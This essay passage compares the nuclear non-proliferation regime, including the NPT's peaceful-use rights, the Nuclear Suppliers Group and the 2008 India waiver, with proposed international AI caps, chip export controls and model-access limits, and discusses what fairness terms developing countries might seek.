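Many writers on AI limits prefer a nuclear precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues count the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among the strongest models for an enforceable AI agreement. All treaty members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

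In exchange, Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* confirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Members also commit to exchanging equipment and knowledge as fully as possible, considering the needs of developing areas. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), adds that inspections must avoid hampering members' economic or technological development.

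Engineers in the 1960s thought that nuclear explosions might be useful for digging canals and harbours, so Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entitled members without nuclear weapons to the benefits at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research. No such service ever operated, which shows that a promised benefit may never arrive. Still, the pricing rule would suit AI. A model's owner could charge a Kenyan clinic for running the model but not for training it.

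India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. China had done so in 1964 and could keep its weapons, while India would have had to give up the option of building them for good. The 2025 draft AI agreement has a similar cut-off, since it exempts models trained before the agreement.

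In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, then authorised secret talks among exporting countries, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first export guidelines in 1978.

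These suppliers decided to restrict sales to all countries, including those that had joined the treaty, which promised them peaceful exchange. The group now has 48 members, including Argentina, Brazil, China, Mexico and South Africa. It decides by consensus, but its guidelines are voluntary. Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in 2001 although 32 of the group's 34 members at the time had objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

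American chip controls resemble this group more than they resemble the treaty. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called the controls of 2022 and 2023 the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips. A data-centre company in Jakarta faces the suppliers' restrictions but has no equivalent of the treaty's Article IV to cite against them.

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers' Group exempted India from its usual rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection. India could buy fuel and reactors for its civilian programme while keeping its weapons programme closed to inspectors. The group said it wanted to contribute to the non-proliferation regime (*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)*, 2008). India's foreign minister welcomed the decision on other grounds, saying it would help the country meet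 its "energy and developmental requirements" (Mukherjee, 2008, in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*).

WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, said that the exception broke the treaty's rules and that the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that opposed it. India is still not a member of the group. In 2016 China was the only member to oppose admitting India without its signing the treaty. Pakistan also applied.

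After 34 years, India obtained most of the nuclear trade it wanted without giving up its weapons, which is encouraging for a large country that stays outside an AI agreement. The episode is discouraging for smaller countries that join, because members of the nuclear treaty had accepted full inspections in return for peaceful trade, then watched India get that trade on easier terms. If the United States later made an exception for Indian or Emirati data centres, members of the AI agreement that had given up their own training projects would have a similar complaint.

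### What the nuclear comparison gets right and wrong

The nuclear treaty is a better model than the climate agreements for handling the danger of a single AI system. One hidden weapons programme could cause a disaster, so the treaty does not give developing countries ten extra years to comply. It also forbids one activity while giving members a right to the permitted ones. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee members the right to buy chips for hospitals, run existing models and train models below the limit.

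The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's voting rules are more generous than those of the 2025 AI draft. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA's board. The nuclear-weapon states can therefore veto an amendment but cannot pass one by themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests something similar for AI, with worldwide representation and permanent seats or extra votes for the leading countries.

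A cap would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect. The five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline, and went on building weapons. Under the AI draft, the United States and China would have to stop large training runs on the same day as everyone else.

Nuclear weapons and AI are much less similar in their economics. Japan and Brazil became no poorer by doing without nuclear weapons, whereas a country that gives up better AI may lose growth. Finke accordingly describes the risks of AI as a mixture of a chance of extinction, like that from nuclear weapons, and lost economic benefits, like those from environmental rules. The right to peaceful use left most nuclear treaty members nearly everything of economic value, so it was a better bargain for them than it would be for members of an AI cap.

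Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Power stations usually need uranium enriched to around 5%, and bombs need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model might help one user design a vaccine and another design a disease. Hatz notes that researchers who compare chips with uranium also point out that chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and that uranium has no equivalent of model weights, which anyone can copy once they are public.

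Governments also have no shared view of what AI could do, as they had of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the superpowers backed the nuclear treaty only after each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI. Even if they did, a treaty between them would solve their own problem first, and Hatz repeats a common criticism that plans led by a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality.

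### Which terms carry over

The environmental terms do not all apply to the same restrictions on AI:

| Term | Export controls | Limits on model access | International cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties | No shared duty to lighten | Simpler security checks for small organisations | Simpler reporting, but the same training limit |
| More time | Notice of new rules and deadlines for licence decisions | Notice before a service ends | Extra months to register a small number of chips |
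| Money | Little basis for a claim | Help with the cost of security checks | Fixed shares from rich countries |
| Technology | Exceptions for small or supervised purchases | Supervised use by a country's security teams | Use of existing models and chips for permitted work |
| Votes | Consultation at most | None over a company's own decisions | A real share, probably with a veto for the leaders |
| Trade penalties | The control is already one | Not useful | Acceptable if any country can join on fair terms |

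For export controls, a developing country should mostly ask for better procedure. BIS gave exporters three days between publishing the November rule and applying it. It could give buyers in São Paulo several months' notice, decide on licences within a fixed time and explain each refusal. The nuclear treaty's wording that inspections should not hamper development would be a reasonable model for such a promise. The United States could do all of this without abandoning the control, so these changes are easier to obtain than compensation.

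The ozone treaty gave poor countries longer to use CFCs, but a staged release of an AI model often makes them wait longer for the benefit. A company could correct some of this by changing how it chooses its first users. If Anthropic considered the share of a country's population at risk as well as the total number of people, a payment system used by half of Botswana could qualify for early access.

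An international cap can keep more of the environmental terms than either of the others, because all countries would share the duty. Some of those terms were credible because a developing country could do less if it did not receive the funding it was promised. A cap cannot keep that sanction, because no country could be allowed to respond to a missed payment by training a dangerous model.

The penalty would have to fall on the donors instead. For example, the agreement could withhold permission for new medium-sized training runs in any rich country that had not paid its share. A late payment to Chad would then cost American or Chinese companies money, which would give them a reason to press their governments to pay. The two leading countries would probably resist such a clause, and under the 2025 draft either of them could block it.
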